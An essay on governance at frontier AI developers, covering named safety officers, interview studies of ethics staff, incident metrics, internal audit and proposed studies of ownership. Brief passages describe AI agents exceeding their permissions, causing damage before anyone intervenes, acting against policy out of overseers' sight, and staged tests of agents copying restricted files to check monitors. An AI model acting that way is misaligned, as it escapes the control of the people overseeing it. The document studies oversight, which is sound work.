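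A framework can also require too little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that a safety policy is unreliable if the chief executive can override safety recommendations. If he overrides one and releases the model, he has still followed the framework, so there is no decoupling for an owner to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 75 percent for how clearly its rules state who makes release decisions and on what basis, but a clear rule can still leave safety staff without a veto.

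The recommendation to name an owner therefore leaves out what the owner can do. Technology companies have already made specific people responsible for ethics, and researchers have interviewed those people about the role.

### What ethics staff could do

In companies, the "owner" of a project oversees it across the organization but is not solely responsible for it. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who owned ethics in this sense or had made it a personal mission. All had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or principals, and the other two were outspoken workers who supervised no one.

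Many of these ethics owners struggled to establish where their work belonged. It overlapped with legal review, product design, research and content moderation, and companies were unsure whether an ethics owner should report to an executive like the chief technical officer or a more outward-facing one like the chief executive. Nearly all said that public criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. This resembles Edelman's account of posts that signal attention to a problem, but the owners whom Metcalf and colleagues met were sincere about the work.

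Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on responsible AI. Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but the staff could not require changes before a launch. They relied on persuasion, and product managers resisted advice that would delay a release. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

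The personal risk fell on whoever spoke up. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave started the AI ethics work at his company, but left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and then have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Another interviewee, Sam, said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because the process made no room for it. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalized backgrounds.

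Metcalf and colleagues warn that companies that treat ethics as a matter of individual judgment can blame individual employees when something goes wrong, turning them into what the researcher M. C. Elish calls "liability sponges." Britain's rules for bankers raise a similar worry about scapegoats, but a senior banker at least has authority over the area she answers for. Staff at frontier developers have also worried about speaking up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," that several current and former employees signed.

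Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff had little authority over products, but some gained influence by building their checks into the normal release process and giving engineers reusable tools. They could also argue that a change would help the company comply with the law or improve the product, but these arguments worked only for some problems. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics." It would be difficult to stop a model this way if it broke no law and pleased customers but could help someone attack a power grid.

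A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with a formal review. Product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and sensitive products then needed a committee's approval. Interviewees usually liked this arrangement, partly because the committee could catch problems that people with less training had missed. The committee resembles ServiCo's pay committee, which could change decisions as well as advise on them.

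Giving product managers responsibility may not be enough either. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by their superiors, although engineers and ethics staff often regard them as gatekeepers who decide what a company releases. They could review their own team's work or protect users' data without much support, but needed the organization's backing to commission an audit or delay a product. Uncertainty and a sense that responsibility was spread among many people held them back.

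Smith and colleagues report that leadership commitment and organizational principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. But they used logistic regression, which estimates odds, and multiplying the odds by 14 can raise the likelihood by a much smaller factor. If 30 percent of managers without committed leaders followed a practice, 14 times the odds would mean that 86 percent of managers with committed leaders did, which is a little under three times the share. Some of the difference may also arise because committed leaders hire managers who would have acted responsibly anyway.

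These studies give a consistent account of why a post without authority achieves little. They are less informative about a post with authority, because few of the interviewees had any. None compares products from companies with and without ethics staff. The people who agreed to be interviewed may also have been unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Most of the work concerned problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users, not catastrophes.

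Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a co-founder who approves releases, is in a very different position from Dave. The interviews are a better guide to what may happen to safety specialists lower down, such as the risk owners in xAI's draft framework. Catalyst's *Who should own AI*, which draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders about inclusion at work, reaches a similar conclusion for companies that use AI. It recommends focusing less on naming an owner and more on who can make which decisions and how the company judges performance.

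### How the safety officer's job differs

A safety officer who prevents a catastrophe has nothing to count, whereas an employer can count its women managers and a hospital can count its infections. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a good officer halves it. Over five years, the company would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe without her and a 95 percent chance with her. Most companies would therefore see no catastrophe in that time whether or not they hired her, so neither the officer nor her employer could learn from the outcome whether she was doing the job well.

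The safety officer may also have to stop the company's main product. A diversity manager usually asks someone to consider another candidate, and the company still fills the job. Much of a safety officer's work can be similar, such as asking for another test. But on the rare occasions that matter most, she has to hold up a release that colleagues have spent months preparing and investors are waiting for. The diversity studies contain little evidence about how a responsible person behaves when pursuing the goal would cost the company that much.

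Delaying an AI model can also give a company's rivals a head start, while promoting more women normally does not. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company that follows ethical rules its competitors ignore puts itself "at a disadvantage." Companies may copy one another's mistakes, too. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely discuss the products they chose not to launch, so an officer who wants to delay a model may find few precedents to cite.

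Owning shares gives the officer a reason to avoid both delays and a catastrophe that would ruin the company. But she can lose no more than the shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else could be far greater. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying its safety officer a fixed salary and no new shares, though that would do little if the officer is a co-founder who already owns a large stake.

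Perhaps the largest difference is that AI agents now do much of the work at AI developers, and no manager sees everything they do. A diversity manager can ask a colleague why he hired one applicant over another, and the colleague may choose more carefully next time because he expects the question. An agent that exists only for one task has no bonus or reputation to protect. There may also be thousands of agents. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that they can do serious damage before anyone intervenes.

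An owner can still be responsible for what agents do, but she has to work through systems. She can decide which computers the agents may reach, what the company records, and which actions need a person's permission. Policy and practice could then decouple in a new way, with every employee following the safety policy while the agents do something it forbids. An officer who talks only to employees would not find out.

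### What a developer could count

A safety officer can get some feedback even when there are no catastrophes, because a developer can count smaller failures, many of which happen often enough to show a trend.

| What to count | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Late tests | Days between a framework's deadline and the finished test | Staff may rush the tests |
| Overdue mitigations | Promised safeguards that staff have not finished on time | Owners may choose distant dates |
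| Gaps in safeguards | Hours that a filter or monitor was off, and how long the gap went unnoticed | A filter can be on and still miss dangerous requests |
| Near misses | Times an agent exceeded its permissions without doing serious harm | Better monitoring finds more of them |
| Staged violations | Share of deliberate test violations that staff or monitors catch | Real violations may be harder to spot |

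Anthropic has disclosed a late round of tests and a gap in its classifiers, which shows that a company can count such lapses. An officer who received a weekly report of the hours without a working filter would probably have noticed the gap in far less than eleven months.

The first two measures are easy to collect and easy to game. Like Ontario's checklist completion rates, they can look excellent without any clear gain in safety. Near misses are a better indicator of danger, but a rising count is ambiguous, because a new officer who persuades engineers to report problems could raise the count while making the company safer. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a research agenda, lists as an open question how companies should design incident reporting that captures the full range of possible dangers.

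Staged violations avoid some of these problems because the person who stages them knows how many there were. A test team could have an agent try to copy restricted files inside a sealed replica of the company's network, then record whether the monitors detected the attempt and how long they took. The team could do this every week, so the officer would get feedback almost as often as an infection-control nurse does. But the tests would cover only violations that someone had thought of. And because no AI catastrophe has happened, nobody knows how well any of these measures predicts one.

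A second reply to the problem of feedback is that work needs an owner more when its results are hard to check. Many people at a company notice if sales fall, but if a safety test slowly becomes useless, perhaps nobody will notice unless it is someone's job to look.

This is a good argument that safety work needs attention, but it doesn't show that an owner would succeed. An owner can do the work badly because of the same difficulty that lets everyone else neglect it. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff spent time on measures of fairness because their companies rewarded measurable results, though changing products might have done more good. A safety owner could similarly spend her time improving the numbers in the table, so she needs someone else to judge whether they mean anything.

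### An auditor for the owner's work

Many large companies have an internal audit function, a team of employees that checks how well the company manages its risks. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should have one too. Judging by public information, none of them seemed to have one when he wrote.

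The proposal is based on the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide the work of managing risk. The first line is the people who make and sell the product. The second is specialists who help them manage its risks and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which does neither job. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

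At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer belongs partly to the first line and partly to the second, and approves the assessments that an auditor would check. Schuett notes that the people who evaluate a model often also develop it, and that they have strong incentives to play down worrying results. An auditor could ask who tested a model, what they left out, and whether anyone had pressed them to reach a convenient conclusion. Auditors could also join the discussion of the results and challenge the interpretation. They could attend other meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only completes the formalities.

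Schuett would also let internal audit receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and her research lead threatens to fire her if she says so. An auditor could take her concern to the board without making dangerous details public. Dave, in Ali and colleagues' study, had no such auditor to turn to.

Schuett acknowledges three main weaknesses of internal audit. Audits can delay decisions and annoy the people being audited. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence a team that is independent on paper. And the benefits depend on the auditors, few of whom know both AI and auditing. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors to begin with. AI auditors also lack the long experience that accountants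 have with fraud, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors could examine the model itself, the technical systems around it, or the company's decision-making. Audits of a model are the most direct check on dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, cause the most delay, and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, so a developer that wants to look responsible at low cost would choose them. It could then report that the right people had signed a risk assessment without learning whether the assessment was any good. An audit that could also cover the tests and the monitoring would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

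How often to audit is another problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would arrive after about three releases. They suggest checking different things at different intervals. Auditors might review committee structure once a year but check the monitoring of AI agents continuously. Gomez and colleagues also favor an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The specialists supply expertise and some independence, and the company can limit who sees its most sensitive information.

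The internal team that the White House Accord requires could become this kind of audit function. It would need to be separate from the safety officer, or she would again be reviewing her own work.

### How to test named ownership

Researchers could try to repeat the 2006 study with AI developers. They would record when each company gave a named person responsibility for its safety framework, then compare overdue mitigations, gaps in safeguards and caught violations before and after that date. To avoid a weakness of the 2006 data, they should also record whether the person could block a release, controlled a budget, and had a second job building models. Outside reviewers would have to collect the outcomes by the same rules at every company, ideally without knowing who was responsible for what.

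The main difficulty is the small number of companies available to study. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced a safety framework, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. With six companies in each group, the group averages would have to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 354 in each group, as in an even split of the 2006 sample, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations would be enough. Collecting figures every month would not solve this, because repeated readings from one company are not independent. In addition, the companies that let reviewers in might be the most careful ones.

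OpenAI's head of preparedness post has changed hands several times, so researchers with access to the company's records could check whether mitigations fell behind when nobody held it. But OpenAI also reorganized its teams and released new models over the same period, so one company's history could only suggest an answer.

An experiment inside the companies would be more informative. Each developer could list its planned mitigations, apart from the most urgent, and randomly choose which get a named owner and which remain a team's shared responsibility. If teams finish 70 percent on time, researchers would need about 290 mitigations in each group to detect an improvement to 80 percent, which 12 developers could supply with about 50 each. The researchers should also have testers try to get around the finished safeguards, since an owner under pressure might finish a poor one on time. Randomizing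 whole projects instead of single mitigations would make owners less likely to take colleagues' time away from the shared work, but the study would then need more mitigations.

That experiment would test whether ownership gets work done, but not whether a named person will stop a dangerous release. Real release decisions like that are too rare to randomize. Developers could instead give safety staff realistic files on invented models, some with a serious danger hidden in the test results. Researchers would choose at random whether one person or a committee decided whether to release each model, and whether an auditor would review the reasoning afterwards. They would then count the dangerous models approved and the safe ones blocked under each arrangement, which would show how well people read the evidence. Participants would probably find it easier to block a release than they would in a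 real decision, because they would not own shares in the invented company or fear a rival's launch.
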